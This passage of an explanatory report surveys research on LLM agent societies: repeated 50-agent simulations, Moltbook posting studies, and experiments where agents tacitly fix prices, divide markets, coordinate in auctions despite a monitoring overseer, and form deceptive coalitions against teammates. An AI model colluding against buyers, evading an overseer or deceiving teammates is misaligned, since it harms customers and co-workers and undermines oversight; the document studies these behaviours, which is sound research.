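Alisch and colleagues describe this as reinforcement, in which contact makes further contact more likely. But sorting could produce the same curve. If only some pairs suit each other from the start, the others drop out early, and the remaining pairs look increasingly durable even though no pair has changed. Repeated runs help distinguish the two explanations, because pairs that suit each other should form again.

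### The pairs that came back

Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, and an average of 81 (6.6%) became sustained dyads in each run. Over all ten runs, 544 different pairs did so at least once, 370 of them in only one run. Some pairs would repeat by luck, so the researchers compared the counts with two chance models.

The simpler model gives every pair the same 6.6% chance in each run. The expected number of pairs that form in at least m of the ten runs is then

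1,225 × P(X ≥ m)

where X is the number of successes in ten independent tries with a 6.6% chance each. For four or more runs this gives 3.5 pairs.

That comparison is too easy to beat because some agents are more sociable than others. Two agents that each have ten lasting partners in every run will often end up together even if neither prefers the other. The stricter model accounts for this by repeatedly picking two sustained dyads from the same run and swapping their partners, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. After many swaps, each agent has as many partners as before, but who those partners are is random. The researchers made 400 shuffled versions of each run.

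| Runs in which the pair formed | Pairs observed | Expected with equal chances | Expected with sociability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 0.29 | 2.2 |

Pairs that formed in four or more runs were 1.9 times as common as the stricter model predicts (p < 0.0025), and pairs that formed in five or more were 2.7 times as common (p = 0.010). One pair formed in seven runs. The excess at four or more runs also appears when the minimum contact for a sustained dyad is set anywhere from five to ten hours, but not when it is set at four.

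Something about particular pairs does draw them together, but it explains few of the ties. The 23 pairs account for 101 of the 806 lasting ties in the ten runs, about one in eight, and the stricter model alone would produce roughly half that many. Measures of the whole society, such as how dense and how clustered the network is, are much more consistent across runs, and 32 of the 37 measures passed the researchers' stability test. The test is lenient, since it allows a standard deviation of up to 71% of the average, but the typical figure was 17%. A single run therefore gives a fair idea of how many lasting ties this society forms, but it is a poor guide to which pairs form them.

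This modest recurrence has appeared with only one combination of model and personas. Alisch and colleagues ran ten more societies with the same personas on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Eleven pairs formed in three or more runs, fewer than the 21.4 expected from sociability alone, and none formed in four or more. If the excess had been as large as the original one, about 3.7 pairs would have been expected to form in four or more runs, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. The test was therefore large enough for the Llama result to count as evidence against a general effect.

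Three other sets of personas on the original model showed no excess either, but they had five runs each, too few to detect even the original effect. On some other models, agents have so many partners that almost any pair will recur, so recurrence reveals little. Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash had sustained contact with 39 of 49 possible partners, and those on GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with 23. The original agents had about three sustained partners each and had 58% of their sustained contact with one of them.

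Outside researchers can't easily check any of this because the study's researchers, who all work at Prior Computers, have not released the proprietary platform that runs the societies. They do offer their analysis scripts and processed data on request.

### What first contact reveals

Alisch and colleagues tested whether agents with similar personalities were more likely to become sustained dyads. They gave personality questionnaires to saved copies of the agents, outside the running society, so that the questions could not affect it. Agents with similar answers were no more likely to become sustained dyads, and agents with similar persona descriptions were only very slightly more likely.

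The messages agents wrote when they first met were a better guide. The researchers ran each message through two other language models, one for emotions and one for traits, and examined each model's internal activity with probes. A probe is a direction in this activity that the researchers had already matched to a particular emotion or trait. The further a message lies in that direction, the more strongly it expresses, for instance, love or extroversion. The researchers used 11 probes for emotions and 241 for traits.

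For each agent, the researchers took the scores from the two hours in which a pair first made contact and subtracted the average of all agents at that time. This leaves a list of numbers, d, that describes how the agent stood out. The alignment of agents A and B is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

alignment = (d_A · d_B) / (|d_A| |d_B|)

It is high if both agents stood out in the same ways, for instance if both were unusually loving and unusually calm. The length |d| measures how strongly an agent stood out, and a pair counts as strong only if both agents stood out strongly.

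Pairs that were both aligned and strong became sustained dyads at 1.24 times the usual hourly rate when judged by emotions, and 1.30 times when judged by traits. The usual rate was 4.2%, so theirs was a little over 5%. Pairs that were only aligned or only strong formed dyads at about the usual rate. The misaligned pairs with the lowest rates formed them at 0.69 times the usual rate when judged by emotions, and 0.59 times when judged by traits.

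None of this requires the agents to have felt anything, because the probes score text. The scores also cover everything an agent wrote in those two hours, including messages to others. Two agents may look aligned because they both joined the same lively public thread, which would also give them more to talk about.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predict ties in an unseen run. They fitted models to nine runs and evaluated them on the tenth using AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher rank to a pair that lasted than to one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

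| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Similarity of persona descriptions | 0.55 |
| How active both agents were before they met | 0.55 |
| Alignment and strength of expression | 0.65 |
| Earlier activity, plus how much the pair talked at first contact and whether both sides did | 0.75 |
| All of these, and the hour they met | 0.76 |

Expression predicts which relationships form again better than persona or earlier activity does, but it adds almost nothing to a model that already includes how much the two agents talked. Perhaps agents that get along write more, or agents that write a lot fall into the same tone. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody changed an agent's tone to see what happened.

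The pattern also appeared with two other persona sets, at least for emotions, and in a single run with GLM-4.5-Air. It did not appear with personas based on real people's survey answers or with Llama 4 Scout. The first Llama run alone would have suggested that the finding held for a second model, because aligned and strong pairs formed at 1.39 times the usual rate by emotion, a larger effect than in the original society. After nine more runs, the average was 1.04, which is not statistically different from 1.

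### Friends picked from a list

The weak role of similarity contradicts a series of experiments in which agents strongly preferred others like themselves. In those experiments, each agent picked from a list of labeled candidates without meeting them.

In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) told a model that it was, say, a 54-year-old Asian woman, Hindu and politically independent, and asked which of 49 other people she would befriend. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, friendships between supporters of different parties were 82% rarer than if friends were chosen at random, or 66% rarer when the model was also shown existing friendships. Among real users in one study of Twitter, they were 47% rarer. GPT-4o, a newer model, produced no cross-party friendships. When asked for reasons, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned politics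 in 86.7% of cases and religion, the next most common reason, in 43%.

In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) grew networks of 350 members. Each newcomer saw one label and the number of connections for up to 50 members, then chose three to connect with. They measured homophily on a scale where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 means all ties joined members with the same label. GPT-4o Mini scored close to 1 on almost every kind of label they tried, and politics had the strongest effect across the four models.

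In Papachristou and Yuan's *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), agents saw one another's hobby, location and favourite colour. A shared favourite colour attracted agents to each other about as much as a shared hobby did.

The method probably explains much of the difference. An agent with a list has nothing to go on except the labels, and it chooses once, at no cost, without finding out whether the other agent is interested. In the free society an agent learns about others by talking to them, and a partner can ignore it. Several details of the list experiments support this explanation:

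- When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed only the number of connections, all four models mostly picked the best-connected members. Once the list included a label such as age or politics, the models relied less on popularity.
- When Chang and colleagues showed one attribute instead of five, homophily on that attribute grew stronger.
- De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023), in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5's built-in preference for certain tokens could concentrate links on a few agents. The networks became more realistic once the researchers removed it.

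The model may also treat the task as a question about people. When Papachristou and Yuan used Facebook friendship data, their agents strongly preferred similar candidates. With company data, which labeled people as managers or subordinates, the preference reversed, and agents often linked to managers. That is a sensible guess about what an ambitious employee would do, but it doesn't show whom an agent would keep talking to.

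The comparison isn't perfect, because most of the list experiments used older models and their largest effect was for politics, while the main null results from the free society were for region and personality. A better test would give the 50 agents a labelled list of one another and compare their picks with the partners they kept.

Both results may matter in practice. An agent that searches a registry also chooses from a labelled list, although Agent Cards describe skills and owners, not politics or religion. Meeting others in a group room or on a public feed is closer to the free society.

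### Swapping memories and personas

Each agent has a fixed persona and a growing memory, and Alisch and colleagues tested which of the two its behaviour depends on. They ran one more society with a 51st agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. They then swapped personas and memories between saved copies of the agents, so that some copies had an ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and others had the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memory.

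All the copies worked through 40 tasks that yield 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The results are averages over twenty ordinary agents, on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| Persona | Memory | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
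| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues summarise this as either part moving an agent about 60% of the way to the donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' average of 0.187, the move is 59% for memory and 53% for persona. Memory's advantage is small but appeared in 15 of the 20 cases. The two shares add up to more than 100%, which is possible because the parts overlap. An agent with the authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian memory, so any agent that receives the memory also receives some of the persona's opinions and tone.

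All twenty swaps share one donor, and it was an extreme character. The notes of a milder agent might move a recipient much less.

Test answers don't show how an agent behaves towards a partner. The researchers therefore also restarted the society after swapping the memory and conversation history of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, whose sustained partners were Mary and Lakesha. Each account kept its persona and the accounts it followed.

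After the exchange, Jacquelynn's account had Leonard's past. In the next 24 hours it sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 in a restart without the exchange. Of the 1,148, 37% went to Leonard's former partners and only 10% to Lakesha, who had received all of the account's messages in the restart without the exchange. Leonard's account, with Jacquelynn's past, sent 272 messages, all to Mary, whose posts still reached it because it followed her. Mary sent it none, compared with 574 in the restart without the exchange, although the exchange had not altered her own memory. She sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn's account.

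Within a day, Mary's side of the relationship had moved with the memory to a different name and persona. This is close to the test proposed for the mill, in which a researcher deletes an agent's notes and checks whether it treats its partner differently. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because the conversation history moved with them.

The effect on partner choice was also weaker on average. Across four accounts that received another agent's memory and history, the balance between private messages and public posts moved 93% of the way to the donor's, but the choice of partners moved only 32%. In two accounts that exchanged personas instead, the balance between private and public moved 13% of the way. Activity changed about equally under either exchange. The 32% may partly reflect who was in Leonard's circle. It included the busiest public posters in the society, so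 an account that became more active would have encountered them anyway.

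## What observers recorded on public platforms for AI agents

One company ran all 50 agents in the society that Alisch and colleagues restarted ten times. On public platforms, agents belong to thousands of people, and nobody can restart them. The best-known platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-style message board that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. Researchers downloaded the posts to see what the agents were doing.

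### How Moltbook works

An owner sets up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model tools, a schedule and memory files. The agent registers with Moltbook and gets a key that lets it post. The owner can then claim the agent with a public post on X. Most agents seem to remain unclaimed. On 6 June 2026 the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (about 7%) were "human-verified".

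Agents visit on a schedule. Schlicht gives the interval as about 30 minutes, while Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, gives it as four hours or more. At each visit the agent reads recent posts, and its model determines whether it posts, comments, votes or does nothing. Posts belong to topic groups called submolts, and each agent has a public reputation score called karma. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) notes that the agents' memory files let them refer to earlier interactions, so lasting relationships are at least possible.

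Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. The site is still running, but few of its registered accounts post. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted 3,479 authors between 19 April and 3 May, about one for every 800 registered accounts.

### What the agents posted about

For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 posts from before 1 February. Two people labelled 381 of them by topic and risk. GPT-5.2 matched 91.86% of their labels and then labelled the full set.

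| Topic | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Socialising | 32.4% |
| Opinions on philosophy, power or taste | 20.3% |
| Technology | 11.8% |
| Agents' own identity | 11.1% |
| Promotion | 10.0% |
| Economics | 9.0% |
| Spam | 3.4% |
| Politics | 1.4% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The "socialising" label covers greetings, casual chat and networking. It classifies posts rather than relationships, so a greeting from an agent that never returns counts the same as a greeting to an old acquaintance. The submolt (topic forum) for introductions had many subscribers but relatively little activity. The Indian Express reports that the most popular threads have been about technical subjects such as software bugs and permissions.

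Jiang and colleagues used a model to label posts, and classed 73% as safe and 18.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The rest were edgy but harmless. Among technology posts, 93% were safe, compared with 40% of political posts. In one hour on 31 January, 66.7% of posts were harmful. The estimate that 1.4% of all posts were malicious is the least certain, because a sample of 381 posts would contain only about five malicious ones, too few to test the model's labels.

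*Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6% of a much larger set of posts and comments under the same three harmful categories. Ten authors in that set wrote a fifth of the harmful material. They received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so votes did almost nothing to penalise them. In Nowak and Sigmund's reputation models, a player's score deters bad conduct only if bad conduct lowers it.

### A few busy accounts

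Activity on Moltbook is very unequal. Cha and Kim looked for posts in which an author speaks for AI agents as a group. To count as a strong identity claim, a post had to identify with AI agents and do at least two of the following:

- claim that agents share the same circumstances,
- contrast them with others, such as humans or AI companies,
- state what agents are owed or what threatens them.

In this analysis, 26 of the 227 authors made such a claim. Two authors made 44% of the claims, and five made 62%. The counts depend on one model's classifications, and a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims it checked. Cha and Kim compare the authors who made the most claims to activists who interpret events for a movement, but acknowledge that an owner's instructions could produce the same posts. They classified each post separately and did not measure social ties.

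In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) mapped who commented on whose posts, using 39,924 accounts, 235,572 posts and 1,540,238 comments. They give no dates for the data. The median account wrote one comment, while the busiest wrote 120,969, or 8% of the total. A densely linked core contained 343 accounts, 0.9% of the network. When the researchers removed a random 20% of accounts, the main connected group kept 78% of its size, close to the maximum possible. When they instead removed the 20% that had commented on posts by the largest number of accounts, the group kept 15%.

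Sodano and colleagues interpret this as the fragility of a society of agents, but some of the busiest commenters were probably spam scripts. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in another Moltbook dataset, almost all on 5 February. Removing accounts like these would fragment the recorded network without ending any relationship.

Another much-cited sign of concentration is weaker than it looks. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook*, calculated how far each network resembles a star, in which one account replies to everybody else. The index was 0.444 for Moltbook and 0.0027 for Reddit. In a large network it is approximately

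(most accounts anyone replied to − average number replied to) / number of accounts

Going by these figures, the busiest account on Moltbook replied to about 17,600 of the 39,557 other accounts, and the busiest on Reddit replied to about 21,000 of 7.9 million. Both replied to similar numbers of accounts, so the index differs mostly because Reddit is much larger.

Other measurements do support the finding of concentration. Among active commenters, the share of accounts that reply to at least x others falls more slowly on Moltbook than on Reddit as x rises. Under the exponents that Zhu and colleagues fitted, each time x doubles, the share falls to about 56% of its previous value on Moltbook and 25% on Reddit. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, attributes 29% of engagement to the top 1% of agents.

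### One-off replies or lasting ties

Zhu and colleagues also measured reciprocity, the share of links that the other side returns. They compared 15 days of Moltbook, from 27 January to 10 February, with a week of Reddit in December 2025.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 420,259 | 9,317,777 |
| Comments | 2,563,222 | 67,081,004 |
| Links that the other side returned | 13.6% | 31.0% |
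| Median time to a post's first comment | 47 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Median time to its last new link | 2.0 hours | 6.7 hours |

The researchers conclude that agents' connections are "instantaneous but fleeting". The low reciprocity suggests that most contact was one-way. The comment times are weaker evidence, because they show how long a post attracts comments, not how long two agents stay in touch. The same pair could meet again under another post. A post can also get a quick comment without any agent watching for it. If 10,000 agents each check the site every four hours, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average.

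Li reports a much lower reciprocity of 1.09%, which he calls 23 times lower than in human social networks. Missing data may explain most of the gap between his figure and that of Zhu and colleagues, because his network has 68,207 links, about a tenth as many as theirs for almost the same period. A dataset with a random 9.8% of all links would contain, on average, only 9.8% of the replies to those links, so a true reciprocity of 13.6% would be measured as about 1.3%. Li also counted only comments on posts, while Zhu and colleagues included replies to comments.

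Later work also found few mutual replies. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared patterns of comments among groups of three accounts on a platform for AI agents and on Reddit. Almost every pattern, including those with mutual replies, was more common on Reddit. The exception was one account commenting on two others that didn't respond.

The way agents met may explain some of this. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts began when an agent commented on a new post with few upvotes, and only 0.8% began with a mention of the other agent. Many accounts also disappeared, so other agents could not build relationships with them. Of the 629 accounts that Li had first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of his data.

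Some pairs had repeated contact. Sodano and colleagues' averages imply 2.6 comments per link, but the comments on a given link could all belong to one thread, and spam may inflate the figure. None of these counts shows whether an agent drew on its memory of a partner.

Agents could also have lasting ties through Moltbook's private messages, since these studies cover only public posts and comments. In the society of 50 agents, private messages were more reciprocal than other contact, so public comments may understate how much agents talk to each other.

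Even if two agents commented back and forth for weeks, outside observers would struggle to tell whether the agents remembered each other or the feed kept showing each of them the other's posts. Deleting one agent's notes would help, but outside observers have no access to them.

### How much of this people wrote

The main objection to all these studies is that people may have written many of the posts or told agents to write them. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that some people appeared to be role-playing as AI. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that a security flaw let outsiders post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that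 did not exist on the site.

Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. He reasoned that an agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post does so at odd times. For each account he calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li's data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, and 9,838 accounts had enough posts to classify. Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44. He called the 15.3% of accounts with a value below 0.5 autonomous, the 54.8% above 1 human-influenced, and the rest unclear.

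These percentages are rough, because an agent can post irregularly without human help. If an agent checks the site every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its visits gets 0.71 and falls in the unclear group. It counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three visits in four. Outages can raise the coefficient further. The site went offline for about 44 hours around the start of February, and an agent with ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 would have a coefficient of 1.5, unless the researcher left out the long gap.

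Li uses the outage to check his method, because every agent needed its access renewed afterwards. But his account is inconsistent. He reports in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that agents on a schedule resumed before human operators did. The timing categories also showed no relation to promotional content or the profiles of the agents' owners.

He also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, among them AI consciousness and Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion. None began with a clearly autonomous account. But he could classify only four of the six first authors by timing, and if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. The source of one theme, the agents' constant writing about "my human", is clearer because the phrase appears in the instructions Moltbook gives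 them.

Human control of several accounts can also look like collusion among independent agents. Four accounts wrote 32% of comments, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to scripts run by a single operator, although the comments varied enough that there may have been several operators.

In February Moltbook added a verification step, a lobster-themed maths puzzle that a language model can read and solve faster than a person. Passing it shows that a model probably helped submit the post, but not that the model decided what to post. Cha and Kim used data from two months after the change and still could not confirm that every account was an agent.

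Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* argues that comments on Moltbook were too numerous and appeared too quickly for people to have written them all, although a person could have prompted any particular striking post. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports a median response time of 16 seconds. Counts of posts, topics and links are useful for describing accounts, whoever controls them, but they are much weaker evidence of what agents would do if left alone, especially since owners write the personas even of agents that post without prompting.

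### Fourteen agents at a dinner

At the New York dinner in autumn 2026, 14 agents shared a chatroom for half an hour. The group was far smaller than Moltbook, but the organiser, Dorothy Chang, knew who owned each agent. She banned links and told the agents to share only what their owners permitted. Her own agent, Margot, asked the others to introduce themselves and name one thing they needed and one they could offer.

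According to The Indian Express, some agents offered to compare notes on useful work, while others misunderstood and asked a question instead of asking for a favour. One agent challenged the others to name a decision that agents could make together without their owners. When Chang read parts of the chat aloud, the owners mostly agreed with their agents' positions. Edmund Cuthbert, whose agent had argued with several others, said the agents "didn't achieve anything".

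Chang's rules and Margot's opening question shaped the conversation, and half an hour was too short to show whether any two agents would seek each other out again. The evening inspired Nitish Garg, who owns the agent Rhea, to build an app where his company's agents can socialise with others.

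## Experiments on price fixing and coalitions among agents

The agents on Moltbook had little to gain from colluding. In other experiments, researchers build markets and team tasks where a few agents can profit at others' expense, and record whether they do.

### Two sellers that cannot talk

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each agent also wrote plans and insights for its next turn, which served as its memory. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions neither mentioned collusion nor revealed that the competitor was a program.

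Each unit cost $1 to make. If both sellers charged $1.47, neither could raise its profit for that period by changing its own price, so this counts as the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge $1.92, the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One version added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With the wording about sales, prices over the last 50 periods averaged $1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. The wording about profitability led to even higher prices, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. An owner could therefore raise prices for buyers by choosing a harmless-looking phrase.

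Repeated-game theory explains high prices by the threat of retaliation, so the researchers looked for signs of that threat in the agents' plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. It charged about 4 cents more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

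Actual retaliation was mild. Under the profitability wording, a seller responded to a competitor's 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 1 cent in the next period. By the market's demand formula, a seller that cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would raise its profit by about a fifth, while an average response would lower the competitor's price by only 3 cents. If large cuts provoke no proportionally stronger reaction than small ones, undercutting would have been profitable. The agents may have kept prices high because they expected price wars that their competitors would not have started.

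The result extends beyond GPT-4. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability wording, and prices averaged $1.79.

### Dividing the market

Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms make the same two products for 50 rounds. The agents chose quantities, and the price of each product followed from the total:

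price = 100 − total quantity/2

Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. The agents saw the last 15 rounds and their own notes, but could not send each other messages and did not know when the game would end.

The table shows what these formulas imply in two cases. In the first, the firms compete in both markets. In the second, each firm makes only its cheaper product and charges the monopoly price. Buyers' surplus is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

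| | Firms compete | Firms divide the markets |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.3 | 70 |
| Units of each product sold | 73.3 | 60 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' surplus, both products | 2,689 | 1,800 |

In one GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues describe, each firm ended up alone in one market. Buyers' surplus was 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% that a complete division of the markets would give. Neither firm returned to a market it had left, although it could have earned an extra 200 that round by selling 20 units there. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood that going back would provoke retaliation. Habit could also explain this, because an agent whose notes tell it to concentrate on one product may keep doing so.

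The firms' different costs also gave them a reason to specialise without colluding. But GPT-4.1 agents still divided the markets when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50, so efficiency can't explain much of the result. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few cut production enough to hurt buyers. Dividing markets doesn't by itself prove harm, because a firm that is alone in a market can still produce enough to keep the price low.

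### What breaks tacit collusion

Both experiments used pairs of identical agents, which may make collusion unusually easy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same market as Fish and colleagues but made the sellers differ. The agents ran on a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each combination. "Patient" agents were told to weight next period's profit at 95% of this period's, and "short-sighted" agents were told to ignore future profit.

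| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see the other's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |

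Q-learning programs use an older method to learn by trial and error how much each price tends to earn. They kept jumping between prices, and the language-model agents eventually lowered theirs. In contrast, the difference in model size slowed collusion but did not prevent it. In the run the researchers describe, the larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow.

Hiding one seller's prices works by making undercutting harder to detect. If a competitor notices a price cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' version of the retaliation condition becomes

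δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + ρ(R − P))

With the payoffs of the bakery and the mill (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), δ must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to last if the competitor notices every price cut, and at least 0.8 if it notices one in four. In the experiment, the seller that couldn't see its competitor's prices mostly stayed at $1.60. The other seller tried to raise prices, got no response, and settled on undercutting the first at $1.55.

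The results for larger numbers of sellers need a correction. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages all use $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers the competitive price is lower, because it has to satisfy

p = 1 + 0.25/(1 − s)

where s is the share of potential buyers that each seller serves. The table uses this formula to compare each market with its own competitive price.

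| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Adding sellers beyond three weakens collusion further, but five sellers still charged well above their competitive price. Keppo and colleagues report no collusion among the five because they count it only when all prices stay within 5% of one another for 100 periods. Buyers can pay too much even when prices vary more than that. The five-seller figure is the average of the lowest price in the last period, so the other sellers charged at least as much.

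### Collusion, confusion or prompting

A high price may also mean that the model is bad at setting prices. Fish and colleagues checked for this by giving each of five models a market to itself. GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs. The other four models never did, so the researchers used only GPT-4 in the two-seller experiment.

Keppo and colleagues tested more directly whether a model was simply overpricing. In the same market and with the same information, their model charged $1.47 when told to ignore the future and $1.80 when told to value it. If it were simply overpricing, it would have done so both times.

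The repeat of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, which had five runs per condition, is less reassuring. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. By the demand formula, each earned only about 7% more than under competition, while the monopoly price would have earned them 51% more. Two short-sighted agents charged $1.05 and made about a tenth of the competitive profit, although their only goal was profit in the current period. Both pairs moved their prices in the direction expected from their instructions, but much too far. The three-seller result with the DeepSeek model is hard to interpret because $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three such products would charge, but it is also a round number that three agents might pick without calculating.

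The influence of prompting is harder to rule out, since every agent needs a prompt. Fish and colleagues found prices above the competitive level with both of their prompt wordings, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. But the agents didn't always follow their instructions as an economist would expect. Fish and colleagues added to the sales wording that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at $1.69.

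Keppo and colleagues argue that the cause of high prices doesn't matter to buyers, who pay the same whether sellers collude or overprice by mistake. The cause does affect how long high prices are likely to last. Sellers that overprice by mistake lose money, so their owners have a reason to correct them, but owners have no such reason to stop profitable collusion.

### Auctions with a chat channel

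*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) separated collusion from prompting more directly, by keeping the goal the same and adding only a way to communicate. It simulated a metal market with five sellers and five buyers, most of them on GPT-4.1. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, sellers named a price they would accept and buyers a price they would pay. The program matched the lowest asking prices with the highest bids, and each pair traded at the average of its two prices.

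In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The sellers' instructions did not suggest using these messages to fix prices. Further sessions added an overseer, a pressing message from the chief executive, or both. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is with so few sessions.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
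|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more similar over time. A second model, which read only their private reasoning, also rated them as more inclined to coordinate. This is good evidence that being able to talk changed what sellers tried to do.

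The evidence that buyers paid more is weaker. The confidence intervals for the trade price overlap, and sellers made less profit with messages than without. Dividing the profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers apparently lost sales by holding out for higher prices.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, any price between $80 and $100 lets all ten trade. An average of $90.52 could therefore be a roughly even split of the gains, while sellers without a channel got slightly less than half.

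The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages. The instructions warned sellers that they would lose their licences if caught colluding. If the overseer gave the messages its highest score for collusion, the program cut all later messages to a few characters. Prices fell, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate within the limit.

The chief executive's message told sellers that management tracked their average price and would decommission them if margins were too low. Prices rose to about $96 and stayed there even with the overseer. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as more collusion, but a seller told to keep its average price high would charge more even without coordinating with others. Testing this would require sessions with the pressure but without the chat channel.

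Prompt wording also affected profits in an auction where agents had no communication channel. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Coalitions inside a team

Agents on the same team can also collude by forming a group that serves itself at the others' expense. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with tasks whose best joint result is known, including scheduling meetings, dividing up software work and transferring patients between hospitals. The agents talk before choosing their actions.

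The main measure is regret, the shortfall from the best joint result. If F(x) is the team's total score for a set of choices x, and x* is the best set, then

regret = F(x*) − F(x)

For example, suppose agents A, B, C and D must each pick one of six jobs worth 10, 8, 6, 6, 2 and 2 points, and two agents that pick the same job get nothing. The best total is 30, which the team reaches if A and B take the 6-point jobs and C and D take the 10- and 8-point jobs. A and B privately agree to take the best two jobs, and tell C and D that somebody has already claimed the 6-point jobs.

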